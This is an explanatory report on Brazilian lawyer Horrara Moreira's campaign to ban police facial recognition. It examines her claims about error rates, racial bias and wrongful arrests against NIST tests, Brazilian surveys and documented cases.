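# Horrara Moreira's arguments on racial bias and wrongful arrests from facial recognition

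## Who is Horrara Moreira, and what does she want banned?

Horrara Moreira is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who argued against police use of facial recognition as coordinator of Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), a campaign to ban the technology from policing and crime control. The software compares a face from a camera or photograph with a database of faces and reports those similar enough to count as a match. Every Brazilian state has projects of this kind, and police use them mainly to find people with open arrest warrants. Moreira argued that the systems pick out the wrong people, that the harm falls mostly on Black Brazilians, and that there is no safe way to use them in the country. In Brazilian statistics, "Black" (*negro*) covers people classed as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown).

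Moreira works in data protection law. An undated speaker biography, Rio2C's *Horrara Moreira*, lists her as the campaign's former coordinator, so she no longer appears to run it. It also lists her as a current researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, which describes itself as an education, research and advocacy organisation. She sits on Rio de Janeiro's municipal data protection council, belongs to AqualtuneLab, a collective concerned with race, law and technology, and is studying for a master's degree in regulation at the Getulio Vargas Foundation. One biography says her law degree is from UNIRIO, the Federal University of the State of Rio de Janeiro, but Rio2C names a separate institution, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

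Moreira has expressed her own views mostly in press interviews. The main text she drafted is the campaign's guide for lawyers and judges, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2022), which grew out of a workshop with public defenders in Rio. Three colleagues revised it, and the campaign credits the content to a collective effort with the group Escola de Ativismo, so the guide is best read as the campaign's position in her wording.

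### The campaign and its open letter

The campaign came out of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of about 60 organisations that work on internet policy. The coalition launched it in June 2022 at the Brazilian Internet Forum (Brasil de Fato, 2023), which met in Natal from 31 May to 3 June, according to the minutes of Brazil's internet steering committee (CGI.br, *Ata Reunião 22/07/2022*, 2022). Moreira told Brasil de Fato that the members saw no safe way to use the technology in Brazil and, given the country's history, expected it to worsen mass imprisonment.

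The founding text is older than the launch. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022) carries the date 8 March 2022, and on 20 June the coalition's secretariat sent it to the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence, with a copy to the ANPD, the national data protection authority. About 50 organisations signed. They included AqualtuneLab, Data Privacy Brasil's research association and CESeC, the research centre whose project O Panóptico monitors facial recognition in Brazilian policing. The signatories make five demands:

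1. Every level of government should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including systems bought from private firms.
2. Governments should stop existing projects, even those in which facial recognition plays a secondary part, and should help people whose rights the systems have violated to seek redress.
3. Governments should publish impact reports that cover spending, the number and characteristics of stops and arrests, and the rates of false positives (alerts that link a person to someone else's record) and false negatives (wanted people whom the system misses).
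4. Companies should refuse to supply the technology for policing, and banks and cooperation agencies should refuse to fund it.
5. Public defenders, prosecutors and the ANPD should work for the ban, in court if necessary.

They reject a moratorium, meaning a suspension until safeguards exist. They consider constant and indiscriminate surveillance a violation in itself, whatever the error rate. They make no exception for serious crimes or missing people.

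The ban would apply only to public security. The signatories take that term from the Constitution, which makes the police responsible for preserving public order and the safety of people and property. The ban would also cover a private company that does such work for the state, or a transport operator that shares its cameras with the police. Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* describes such an arrangement in Rio, where transport companies gave access to more than 1,000 cameras to the Military Police, the state force that patrols the streets.

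Unlocking a phone with one's face would remain lawful. Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024), the German political foundation that also supported the guide, distinguishes verifying a person from identifying one. A phone verifies by checking one face against the stored face of an owner who chose the feature, while a police camera identifies by comparing each passer-by with a list of other people. But the campaign defines its ban by the technology's purpose, not by this technical distinction. Among the uses outside policing, Moreira lists airport boarding, the "proof of life" that pensioners give to the social security institute, and metro cameras that read passengers' emotions for advertisers. The ban would cover none of these, though the signatories also call other forms of biometric surveillance a grave problem and leave them to other campaigns.

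*Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?* compares Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira with two other Brazilian movements for a ban, #SaiDaMinhaCara and Sem Câmera na Minha Cara, and finds that they mobilise people mainly online. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira also gathered public support for a formal complaint against Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera programme. Seven organisations, including AqualtuneLab and CESeC, filed the complaint with the city's municipal audit court on 24 March 2023.

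### From the camera to the street stop

In an interview with Brasil de Fato for Data Protection Day, Moreira insisted that people need to understand how the technology works before they judge it. Her account, supplemented here with the guide and some technical detail, starts with a camera filming everyone who passes on a beach or in a park, stadium or square. Software detects a face in the image and converts it into a string of numbers that represents its features. It then compares those numbers with those of each person on a watchlist, the database of wanted people or suspects, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes the match threshold, a cut-off that someone chose when configuring the system, the police receive an alert and an officer stops the person in the street.

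Lowering that cut-off helps the police find more of the people they are looking for, but it also leads them to stop more people by mistake. The similarity score is also easy to misread. In a 2019 case from Rio that Moreira includes in the guide, a news report put the chance that a woman was a particular fugitive at more than 70 per cent, but she was someone else. A score of 70 does not mean that seven in ten such alerts are right, because that proportion also depends on how many of the people who walk past the camera are on the watchlist.

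Moreira's objection in the interview starts with these settings. She asks who defines a suspect, how similar two faces must be before a stop is acceptable, and how often the system may be wrong. People would still have to make these choices if the algorithm were more accurate.

Police can also run the comparison after the event, when an investigator takes a face from recorded footage and the software searches a database for similar ones. A mistake can then send an innocent person into a criminal inquiry instead of a brief street stop. In the guide, Moreira includes both alerts from live cameras and a case in which police in the Federal District compared footage from a bus with their own photographs, so the campaign evidently objects to both uses. The open letter is less clear. The signatories mention in a footnote that jurists distinguish public security from criminal prosecution, but they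 don't say which category an investigator's search belongs to.

Both uses differ from photographic recognition, in which a victim or witness picks a suspect from police photographs. Moreira opens the guide with this distinction because, she writes, many people confuse the two. Photographic recognition is a human procedure and comes under article 226 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The guide lists it among the main causes of judicial error in Brazil and attributes its errors to false memories, suggestion by officers, scant regulation and poor training. It includes a headline about a man wrongly accused nine times in this way. Moreira argues that replacing the procedure with facial recognition wouldn't solve the problem, because the software is inefficient and also errs often. The distinction also weakens careless versions of her own argument, since a wrongful arrest that began with a police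 photo album is not evidence about the software.

### The gap in data protection law

Moreira distinguishes privacy, the right to be left alone, from data protection, which concerns the use of any information that makes a person identifiable. Brazil's 2018 general data protection law (LGPD) classes biometric data, such as facial features, as sensitive and gives them more protection. Constitutional Amendment 115 of 2022 made data protection a fundamental right (Data Privacy Brasil, *Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, 2026).

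Article 4 of the LGPD excludes data processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation and leaves it to a separate statute, which Congress has yet to pass. The Comissão de Juristas da Câmara dos Deputados offered a first draft in its *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020). A federal deputy, Coronel Armando, introduced a competing text, Bill 1515/2022, in 2022. IRIS and LAPIN's *Análise comparativa entre o anteprojeto de LGPD Penal e o PL 1515/2022* (2022) compares the two. Coronel Armando's text was still a bill in May 2026, as shown by Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Indicação 55/2026* (2026), a request for permission to prepare a legal opinion on it. Bill 2338/2023, the general artificial intelligence bill that the Senate passed in December 2024, would also govern some police uses.

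In December 2023 Moreira told Brasil de Fato that no Brazilian legislation authorises the state to use facial recognition and process the resulting data. INCLO (2025), an international network of civil liberties organisations, says the technology is spreading through Brazilian policing without any regulation. Brazil does lack a dedicated federal statute, but the constitutional right still binds police as it binds any other public body. The projects also have an administrative basis in the federal Justice Ministry's Order 793 of 2019, which, as Moreira notes in the guide, lets states spend money from the National Public Security Fund on facial recognition.

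Without a statute, no general rule sets who may go on a watchlist, how high the threshold must be, or how long the police may keep the images. In the guide, Moreira calls the available information on storage and sharing obscure, and asks whether municipal guards, state police and the intelligence agency should all have access. A new statute could settle these questions, but the campaign's signatories write that the dangers would remain even with such a law in force. The lack of a statute is therefore an argument against using the technology now, but a permanent ban has to be justified on other grounds.

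### The number of projects

At the time of that December 2023 interview, the usual figure for Brazil was about 200 projects. It came from O Panóptico, which had counted at least 195, with some in every state, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders (DPU), counted 337 active projects, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. In September 2025, CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, gave the Chamber of Deputies a figure of 442 projects and 87 million people, roughly four in ten Brazilians, in his slides *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*.

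Facial recognition is clearly spreading, but how fast is less clear. A project can be a handful of cameras in a small town or a network across a state, and a count of "active" projects may leave out some that a broader count includes. The population figures show how many people the systems could reach, not how many they have scanned. All of these numbers come from a centre that signed the letter for a ban, although journalists and public defenders use its counts.

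Arrest totals show the same pattern. CESeC identified 509 arrests through facial recognition nationwide between 2019 and 2022, and Nunes cautioned that the true number was much higher. Cândido (2026), in *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas com mandados*, reports more than 2,500 arrests of people with open warrants since 2025 in the state of Minas Gerais alone. Supporters see these arrests as the benefit of the technology, but the total doesn't show how many other people the police stopped by mistake.

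### Her argument in four claims

Moreira also objects to the expense. She cites O Panóptico's calculation that the money Bahia spent on facial recognition could have run a major hospital for 32 years and paid for 1,500 ambulances. But her case rests mainly on four claims.

1. The systems make errors, and the errors lead to wrongful stops and arrests. The failure that worries her is a false link between an innocent person and a suspect's record, to which she says every citizen is exposed. She told Expresso Carioca that the justice system adds errors of its own, such as warrants that have expired or that the person has already served. Better software would do nothing about those.

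2. The harm falls disproportionately on Black people. Moreira says that research shows more errors on the faces of Black people and of trans people, and that the technology feeds the disproportionate imprisonment of Black Brazilians. She told Expresso Carioca that the problem would survive even if errors fell almost to zero, because biased training could lead a machine to indicate that Black people commit more crimes. That explanation fits crime-prediction software better than face matching, which estimates whether two images show the same person and makes no forecast about crime. Her wider point does not depend on it. An accurate system can still have unequal effects if the police put more Black people on the watchlist or more cameras in Black neighbourhoods.

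3. The cameras put everyone under surveillance. They are usually unmarked, she says, and the images can show where a person was and with whom, which a government could use to pursue minorities or political opponents. Greater accuracy makes this worse, since a system that recognises people reliably also tracks them reliably.

4. No form of regulated use would be safe in Brazil. In her interviews Moreira ties this to the country's history of imprisonment and to the secrecy around the systems. The open letter, which she signed up to promote as coordinator, goes further, and its signatories hold that the problems are inseparable from the technology's use in policing anywhere.

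## How often does police facial recognition make mistakes, and does it err more on Black faces?

In her 2022 guide for jurists, Moreira cites four figures, two from Brazil and two from abroad, to support the claim that facial recognition systems often fail. Three are failure rates of between 63 and 96 per cent, and the fourth is a success rate of 3.6 per cent. None of them measures the chance that a camera will mistake a passer-by for a wanted person, though a reader could easily think they do.

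### What the four figures measure

The figure from Rio comes closest to the harm that worries Moreira, because it counts people detained over a false match. In 2019 police detained 11 people at the Maracanã football stadium because of facial recognition, and in seven cases the system had misidentified the person. Moreira cites *Um Rio de olhos seletivos*, a 2022 CESeC study by Pablo Nunes, Mariah Rafaela Silva and Samuel R. de Oliveira. The errors made up 64 per cent of the detentions, which the guide rounds down to 63. With so few cases, two more errors would have raised the share to 82 per cent, and two fewer would have lowered it to 45.

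In Bahia, 3.6 per cent of 903 alerts in 2019 led to arrest warrants, or fewer than 34 people, according to an Intercept Brasil article that Moreira cites. Police look mainly for people who already have a warrant against them, so the figure presumably counts warrants that officers served. The other 96 per cent were not all false matches, because a correct alert can lead to no arrest if the person has left before officers arrive or the warrant has expired. Moreira uses the figure to argue that the technology fails the principle of efficiency, and compares it with the R$665 million that Bahia spent on such systems in 2021. The figure is some evidence of a poor return, although the spending came two years after the alerts. But when she then writes that the same pattern of failure recurs abroad, she treats a low yield as if it were a high error rate.

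Moreira takes the Detroit figure of 96 per cent from a 2020 article in Vice. It is the city police chief's estimate of what would happen if investigators relied on the software alone to name a suspect, and it isn't based on testing. It applies to searches with a photograph after a crime, not to alerts from live cameras.

For London, Moreira cites a report in the magazine Época Negócios on research from the University of Essex. The researchers observed police trials of live cameras and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The 81 per cent they could not confirm is therefore a share of the matches the system flagged, and the number of matches is again small.

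More recent Brazilian evidence is similar. Rodrigues, reporting for Agência Brasil on a 2025 survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders, writes that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a mistaken identification. The researchers also criticize the systems' lack of transparency and uniform technical standards, so the survey's national figure probably rests on incomplete records.

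### How a small error rate produces many wrong alerts

The false positive rate and the share of alerts that are wrong have different denominators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit, defines the false positive rate as the proportion of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. For a street camera, this is false positives divided by all the scanned people who are not on the watchlist. The share of alerts that are wrong is false positives divided by all alerts.

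A system can have a low false positive rate even when most of its alerts are wrong. In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 people at a festival. Ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system catches nine. The false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, so the other 99,990 people set off about 10 false alerts. Police receive about 19 alerts, and slightly more than half are wrong, yet the company that sold the system could truthfully advertise that it clears 99.99 per cent of innocent people.

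If the false positive rate is three times as high for one half of the crowd, that half sets off about 15 false alerts and the other half about 5, so the first half bears three quarters of the mistakes. Any one person in that half still has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of a false alert that day.

The length of the watchlist matters as well. NIST explains that most search algorithms compare a face with every entry in the database one by one, and that a false positive occurs unless all of those comparisons fall below the threshold. If *f* is the chance of a false match in a single comparison and *N* is the number of people on the list, then:

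false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When *f* is tiny, this is roughly *N* times *f*. With 1,000 people on the list and a false match chance of 1 in 10 million per comparison, the rate is the 1 in 10,000 used above. With 10,000 people on the list, the same software produces ten times as many false alerts. The formula does not fit every product, because a significant minority of algorithms search in other ways.

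| Invented scenario, 100,000 people scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Triple that rate for half the crowd | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| Watchlist ten times as long, with no more wanted people in the crowd | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| Better software, with a rate of 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9 | 1% |

The high percentages from Rio and London are therefore compatible with software that rarely errs on any given face, so they don't measure how good the algorithm is. But they are relevant to Moreira's question to jurists about whether a match is good evidence. An officer or judge with an alert needs to know how often such alerts are right, and a low false positive rate is not enough to establish that. The last row shows that the answer could also be reassuring. Brazilian police would have to publish the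 number of people scanned, the number of alerts and the outcome of each alert before anyone could say which row describes their systems.

### The evidence on race

Moreira gives poor accuracy for *preto* and *pardo* people as one reason for a ban, but none of the guide's four figures compares racial groups. When she made the claim about Black and trans faces to Brasil de Fato, she referred to research in general. She fears that the technology will falsely link someone to a suspect's record, so evidence on false positives matters most here.

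The best-known study on this question, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested commercial gender classification software, which guesses whether a face is male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men. Rápido no Ar wrongly presents these errors as failures by facial recognition to identify people. The results showed that commercial face analysis could work far worse for dark-skinned women, but the study did not measure how often a police camera would confuse one such woman with another.

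In 2019, NIST tested how well facial recognition software could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. NIST also tested database searches, which are closer to what police do, using 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database, and found more false positives for African American women. The gap did not appear in every algorithm, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

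The 2025 survey by CESeC and the public defenders also reports that error rates are "in some cases" 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. That qualification matters because a police force that bought one of the better algorithms in the 2019 test would have had a much smaller problem than a force that bought one of the worst.

NIST has continued to test newly submitted algorithms, and last updated the tables in its *FRTE Demographics* in March 2025. The test is demanding because it compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, the pairs that software is most likely to confuse. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match, then calculates how much the rate varies between groups, such as people born in East Africa and people born in Eastern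 Europe. But these groups are based on region of birth, which doesn't correspond to Brazil's racial categories.

Vendors now compete on these results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, reports that its algorithm came first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities, and ranks in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The company is describing its own product, but its claims are consistent with NIST's earlier finding that accuracy and fairness often go together. A large racial gap is evidently not inherent in the technology. Whether a police force has one depends on which algorithm it bought, how it set the threshold and what its cameras capture.

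In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to Brazilian conditions. They used software to match 547,519 frames from compressed public videos of 5,103 elected politicians against 70,861 official portraits from Brazil's electoral court. The politicians had declared their own race in the electoral records. The software's first choice was the right person 99.97 per cent of the time on the clearest frames and 98.97 per cent on medium-quality frames, with near-perfect accuracy for every racial group on both. On the worst frames, which were dark, blurred, partly covered or in profile, overall accuracy fell to 19.1 per cent. On these, the software was most accurate for white politicians, followed by *preto* and *pardo* politicians, who had similar results, and least accurate for Asian and Indigenous politicians.

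Street cameras often capture faces from a distance, at an angle or in poor light, so the worst frames may be the most relevant to policing. But those frames made up only 5 per cent of the total, and the researchers sorted frames by how closely the software scored them against the portrait, so accuracy in that group is low partly by definition. More importantly for Moreira's claim, everyone in this test had a portrait in the database, so it measured how often the software failed to find the right person, not how often it would wrongly match someone who was not on a list. In a second test, some of the people had no portrait in the database, as with a watchlist. The order of the groups changed, and accuracy was highest for Indigenous politicians, lowest for Asian politicians, and near the average for white, *preto* and *pardo* politicians. Diano and colleagues tested only one model, and they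 caution that electoral quotas and public funding may influence how politicians declare their race.

In the magazine article *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial* (2026), the computer scientist Nina da Hora describes another Brazilian test, at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), in which three AI architectures all failed on the same faces. The cause is probably something the architectures share, such as the photographs developers train them on or the way they crop and straighten a face before analysing it. That would make it harder for a police force to avoid the problem by changing supplier. Shared failures alone don't establish a racial gap, which researchers can only do by comparing error rates for each group at the same threshold.

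Da Hora is herself a researcher at Unicamp, and Cliffipedia's *Nina da Hora* lists her as a member of Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira. Her account of the findings is therefore not independent support for the campaign, though the findings may well be right. She also makes a theoretical argument that does not depend on error rates. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), she calls replacing a living face with a string of numbers "computational epistemicide", meaning that institutions come to treat the numbers as the person's identity and disregard other ways of knowing who someone is.

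All of these are laboratory tests, and none covers a system that Brazilian police use. Miguel (2026) argues in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* that nobody can know whether São Paulo's programme reproduces racist policing, because it is a "black box". Nunes told the Chamber of Deputies in September 2025 that studies from that year showed the biases persisting despite technical progress, but the slides do not name the studies. Moreira's claim is well founded for many algorithms, especially older ones, but for the systems now used on Brazilian streets it is a reasonable suspicion. The police could confirm or dispel it by publishing their data.

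There is less evidence for Moreira's claim about trans people. NIST sorts its subjects into two sexes, so its tables cannot show whether trans people face more errors. In the guide, Moreira suggests that errors may arise because ageing, bodily changes and changes of gender can alter a person's features. This would explain why a system might fail to match a trans woman with an old photograph of herself, but not why it would link her to a stranger on a watchlist, which is the error Moreira describes in the interview.

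### Training data and the watchlist

Moreira attributes the racial gap to how developers train the software. She told Expresso Carioca that they give the software a database of faces to learn from, define criteria for who is a man, a woman, white or Black, and teach it to recognise those patterns. She said that any bias in that training affects the software's precision, and that the training is not transparent.

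Moreira's conclusion about biased training holds for face matching, although her description of the process belongs to a different kind of software. A system that classifies gender learns from photographs labeled "man" or "woman", while matching software generally learns from photographs labeled with each person's identity. During training, as da Hora explains, matching software adjusts its calculations until pictures of the same person produce similar strings of numbers and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. It needs no definition of "Black" to do this. But if the training set contains few Black people, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and two strangers can end up with numbers close enough to pass the threshold. NIST also gives under-representation in training data as a possible cause of higher false positive rates.

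Training data does not explain every gap in error rates. False negatives depend heavily on image quality, and NIST notes that poor lighting or under-exposure of dark skin raises them. A camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people also raises them. A more diverse training set would not fix errors caused by bad lighting at a metro entrance. The errors there would mostly be failures to recognize wanted people with dark skin, which are a problem for the police but do not lead to false accusations.

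The training data argument also complicates the campaign for a ban. If the errors come from having too few Black faces in the data, the obvious remedy is to add more, and the better results in NIST's tests suggest that developers can narrow the gap. Moreira, however, does not accept greater accuracy as a solution.

One reason Moreira gives is that a machine with more information about Black people may indicate that they commit more crimes. But adding Black faces to a facial recognition system's training set should make it better at telling Black people apart. Her concern applies instead to crime prediction. Da Hora gives the example of PredPol, an American product that turned a neighbourhood's history of reported crime into a risk score, which police then used to plan patrols. If police record more offences in Black neighbourhoods because they patrol them more, such a system will send them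 back to the same neighbourhoods.

The remark is stronger if the "information" is the watchlist instead of the training set. Suppose, as another invented example, that a watchlist contains 800 Black people and 200 white people, and that the software is equally accurate for both groups and only confuses people of the same group. That last assumption exaggerates a real tendency, since NIST attributes most false positives to anatomical similarity between faces. Each Black passer-by then has 800 chances of a false match, compared with 200 for each white passer-by, so the false positive rate is four times as high for Black people even though the algorithm has no racial bias. If the software is also three times as likely to confuse two Black faces as two white ones, the ratio rises to twelve.

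NIST warns that demographic effects grow when the affected group is present both in the database and among the people scanned. A police force could therefore buy the fairest algorithm on the market and still mistakenly stop Black people more often than others. The size of the gap would depend on whom the courts and police had put in the database, and better training data would not change that.

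## What do the wrongful arrests and the share of Black people among those arrested show?

Police can also wrongly arrest someone whose face the software recognised correctly, if the watchlist is wrong. In her interview with Expresso Carioca, Moreira distinguished false matches from the justice system's own errors, such as expired or already served warrants. Better software would reduce only the false matches, and it might even increase arrests on outdated warrants because it would recognise more of the people named in them.

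### Outdated warrants

São Paulo's figures separate facial recognition errors from errors in the records. When officers take someone to a police station after an alert from Smart Sampa and later release them, the city government, the Prefeitura de São Paulo, records one of three reasons: nobody had cleared the warrant from the national database, the person's records were inconsistent, or the facial recognition was wrong. The news site Núcleo Jornalismo obtained the programme's data for November 2024 to November 2025, and Miguel reports that officers wrongly took 211 people to stations in that time. Uncleared warrants accounted for 67 per cent of the cases, or about 141 people. Facial recognition errors accounted for 28 per cent, or about 59 people, so perfect matching would not have prevented most of the cases.

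This split probably understates the share of false matches among all mistaken stops. The city counts people released on the spot separately, and officers can clear up a false match more easily in the street because the person's identity card shows a different name from the one in the alert. When the warrant is outdated, the system has identified the right person, so the name on the card matches the alert.

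One of the 141 was a man whom officers handcuffed at a public health clinic. His warrant dated from 2018 and was still in the database, although he was already serving his sentence in an open regime, which lets convicted people work outside prison. He spent a night in custody before a judge noticed the error at a hearing the next day. By then the city had celebrated the arrest in a YouTube video, which his colleagues saw while he was applying for a job as a driver. The state's lawyers blamed the database, which the National Justice Council maintains, and said the officers had only acted on the alert. São Paulo's court of justice found the state at fault and awarded him R$5,000.

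Reports of "mistaken arrests" often blur this distinction. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, states that more than 8 per cent of Smart Sampa's detainees were released because of "identification errors". If that percentage covers the same kinds of release as the city's data, the software had correctly identified most of the people released.

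Outdated warrants are a weaker argument for a ban than false matches. An officer who looked up the man's name during an ordinary traffic stop would have found the same warrant, and the courts could update the database whether or not the police used cameras. But cameras check everyone who passes, so they can lead to many more arrests from the same number of old warrants.

### The five cases in the guide

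In her 2022 guide, Moreira describes five cases, all of which she presents as misidentifications. Three began with an alert from a live camera:

- In Rio in 2019, cameras picked out a woman sitting on a pavement as someone convicted of homicide. Police took her to a station and released her only after relatives arrived with her identity document. The convicted woman was already in prison, so both of Moreira's sources of error were present: the match was false, and police no longer had any reason to look for the person on the list.
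- In Salvador in 2020, police stopped a disabled man of 25 whom the system had taken for a robbery suspect. His mother, who was with him, said an officer approached with a gun to his head. She showed the officer her son's identity card, and he apologised. Police did not arrest the man.
- In Salvador in 2021, military police stopped Davi, an administrative assistant, at a bus stop after work. They told him that the system had identified him in the metro and followed him through 15 stations. They compared the wanted man's picture with Davi's identity card and realised their mistake. He too was stopped but not arrested.

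The other two cases began with a search of images after a crime. In 2019, police in the Federal District compared footage of a bus robbery with photographs in their database and named Eduardo Wendel Pereira dos Santos, aged 23, as the robber. He was at a registry office with his mother during the robbery. Moreira mentions a police inquiry against him but no arrest.

José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer, was detained the longest of the five. He lived in Ilha Grande, in the north-eastern state of Piauí, but in 2021 the Federal District police's identification institute used facial recognition to link him to a credit card fraud in the district. Police in Piauí came to his home, treated him roughly and took him away without explanation. He spent three days in custody before the police admitted the error, and he says he lost work and still suffers emotionally.

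Leitão's case also shows why a false match can be harder to correct when it comes from an image search than from a live alert. With a live alert, the police are looking for a named person, and an identity card can show that they have stopped someone else. In an image search, the police don't know the culprit's name and get one from the software, so Leitão's identity card could only confirm that he was the man they had been given. To clear himself, a person in his position needs an alibi, as dos Santos had, or other evidence about the crime.

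The police therefore need to test the software's suggestion before they act on it. In Rio, a 2023 civil police resolution lets the investigating officer decide whether forensic experts should examine a result. Denise Rivera, a forensic expert at the state public defender's office, told the news agency Agência Pública that the examination should be compulsory. The agency's 2024 investigation, published in Brasil de Fato, also cites United Nations guidelines under which police should treat such images as leads and confirm a person's identity by more reliable means, such as fingerprints. Such a rule might have prevented Leitão's arrest even with the same software.

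Moreira writes that the cases in the guide are not isolated and that all of them involve *preto*, *pardo* or other non-white people. The five cases show that false matches have led to detention, armed stops and a criminal inquiry. They can't show how often this happens or whether it happens more often to Black people, because Moreira chose them to illustrate the problem. Measuring a racial difference would require a record of every false match, including those involving white people, and the racial make-up of the crowds the cameras scanned.

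### Cases since the guide

CESeC has since gathered a larger set of 24 apparent failures between 2019 and April 2025. Rodrigues describes the best known. In April 2024, military police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer, from the stands during the final of Sergipe's state football championship in Aracaju. They took him to a room, searched him roughly, questioned him and checked his documents before telling him that the system had mistaken him for a fugitive. Bastos described the episode on social media, and the reaction led the state government to suspend the military police's use of the technology. Police had reportedly already used it to detain more than ten people.

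Police also stopped a woman repeatedly at a festival in Aracaju because of false matches, though accounts differ on the year. A count of victims would not show these repeated stops. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may set off an alert at every camera, even after an officer apologizes, until the police change the list or the match threshold.

In April 2025, police in São Paulo held an 80-year-old Black man for 10 hours after cameras at a public health clinic matched him with a white man accused of rape. The Brazilian human rights organisation Conectas cites the case as an example of the technology's discriminatory bias in *De olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), the Portuguese edition of a report by INCLO. The match was wrong, but it doesn't fit the usual explanation that software struggles to tell one Black person from another. The case also suggests that the officers gave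 the alert too much weight, since they could have compared the two men's appearance themselves. Conectas also mentions a pregnant woman whom a system identified at a public health unit. According to press reports, rough treatment by officers caused her to give birth early. Conectas does not say whether the match was wrong, so the case is clearer evidence about police conduct than about the software.

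The police sometimes dispute that facial recognition was involved. On 17 April 2024, three military police officers stopped Natan Silva, aged 24, at a dental clinic in Rio and told him there was a warrant against him. He told Agência Pública that they held a gun to his back and put him in a police car before accepting that he was not the injured man in their photograph. When he asked how they had found him, they pointed to a camera on the other side of Bonsucesso train station. The force later said it had no record of an alert in the area that day. But the officers had also shown Silva a picture of himself that seemed to be about a week old, so an earlier alert could explain the stop, and his account and the force's statement may both be true.

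The force told the agency that it uses three checks: staff review the video, an officer approaches the person, and a police station confirms the identity and the warrant. The last check happens only after police have detained the person. On New Year's Eve, police in Rio detained a woman and soon released her after the final check showed that the warrant register was out of date.

The known cases are clearly a small fraction of the total. CESeC found 24 nationwide over more than six years, while São Paulo alone recorded about 59 people taken to a station over facial recognition errors in a single year. Cases tend to become public when the person complains, finds a lawyer or attracts a journalist's attention, so the share of Black people among known cases could be higher or lower than among all cases. Poorer Black victims may find it harder to make their cases public, but campaigners and reporters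 investigating racism may also be more likely to look for them.

### Where the 90.5 per cent figure comes from

The statistic usually cited with these cases is that 90.5 per cent of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil are Black. Moreira does not cite it in the guide or in her Expresso Carioca interview. The figure comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network that monitors violence and policing. The network's researchers found 151 arrests in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba between March and October 2019. Pablo Nunes, then one of the network's coordinators, told Brasil de Fato that the researchers had to collect cases from the press and police announcements because state governments released so little information.

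The network calculated the percentage only from those of the 151 cases in which it had information on race or an image of the person. The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* puts the number of such cases at 42, which means that 38 of the 42 people were Black. The race of the other 109 is unknown. The Black share of all 151 could therefore be anywhere from 25 per cent, if the other 109 were all white, to 97 per cent, if they were all Black. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share depends heavily on whether the 42 resembled the rest. They may not have, because the police and the press choose whose pictures to publish.

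News reports soon dropped these qualifications. A later article in Brasil de Fato applies "more than 90%" to all 151 people. The Rio Times makes a more serious mistake and says police arrested all 151 "without reason", although the network counted every arrest it could find, whether or not it was wrongful. In November 2026, Bonde's *Levantamento aponta que 90% dos presos por reconhecimento facial são negros* reported the figure without its date or sample size, so a reader would take it for a current national statistic.

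### What the figure should be compared with

Whether a Black share of 90.5 per cent is surprisingly high depends on what it is compared with. Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (2021), a research organisation, puts the Black share of Brazil's prisoners at 66.7 per cent in 2019. But Bahia accounted for 51.7 per cent of the arrests the network recorded, and about 80 per cent of Bahia's residents are Black, according to the 2022 census. Rio de Janeiro state accounted for another 37.1 per cent, and Brasil de Fato reports that 51 per cent of its residents declare themselves Black.

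These numbers allow a rough estimate. If arrests in each state had mirrored its population, the expected Black share would have been at most:

(0.517 × 80%) + (0.371 × 51%) + (0.106 × 100%) ≈ 71%

The last term counts everyone in Santa Catarina and Paraíba as Black, which overstates the Black share there. If 42 people were drawn at random from a population that was 71 per cent Black, the chance of finding 38 or more Black people would be about 1 in 400. If all 42 arrests had been in Bahia, where the population is 80 per cent Black, the chance would be about 1 in 17. The survey therefore suggests that Black people were over-represented, but by less than a comparison with the national prison population would imply. These odds are only a guide, because the 42 arrests were not a random sample.

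| Group | Black share |
|---|---|
| People arrested through facial recognition in four states in 2019, where race was known | 90.5% |
| People killed by police in Rio state in 2019 | 86% |
| People wrongly jailed after photographic recognition, 2012–2020, where race was known | 81% |
| Residents of Bahia | about 80% |
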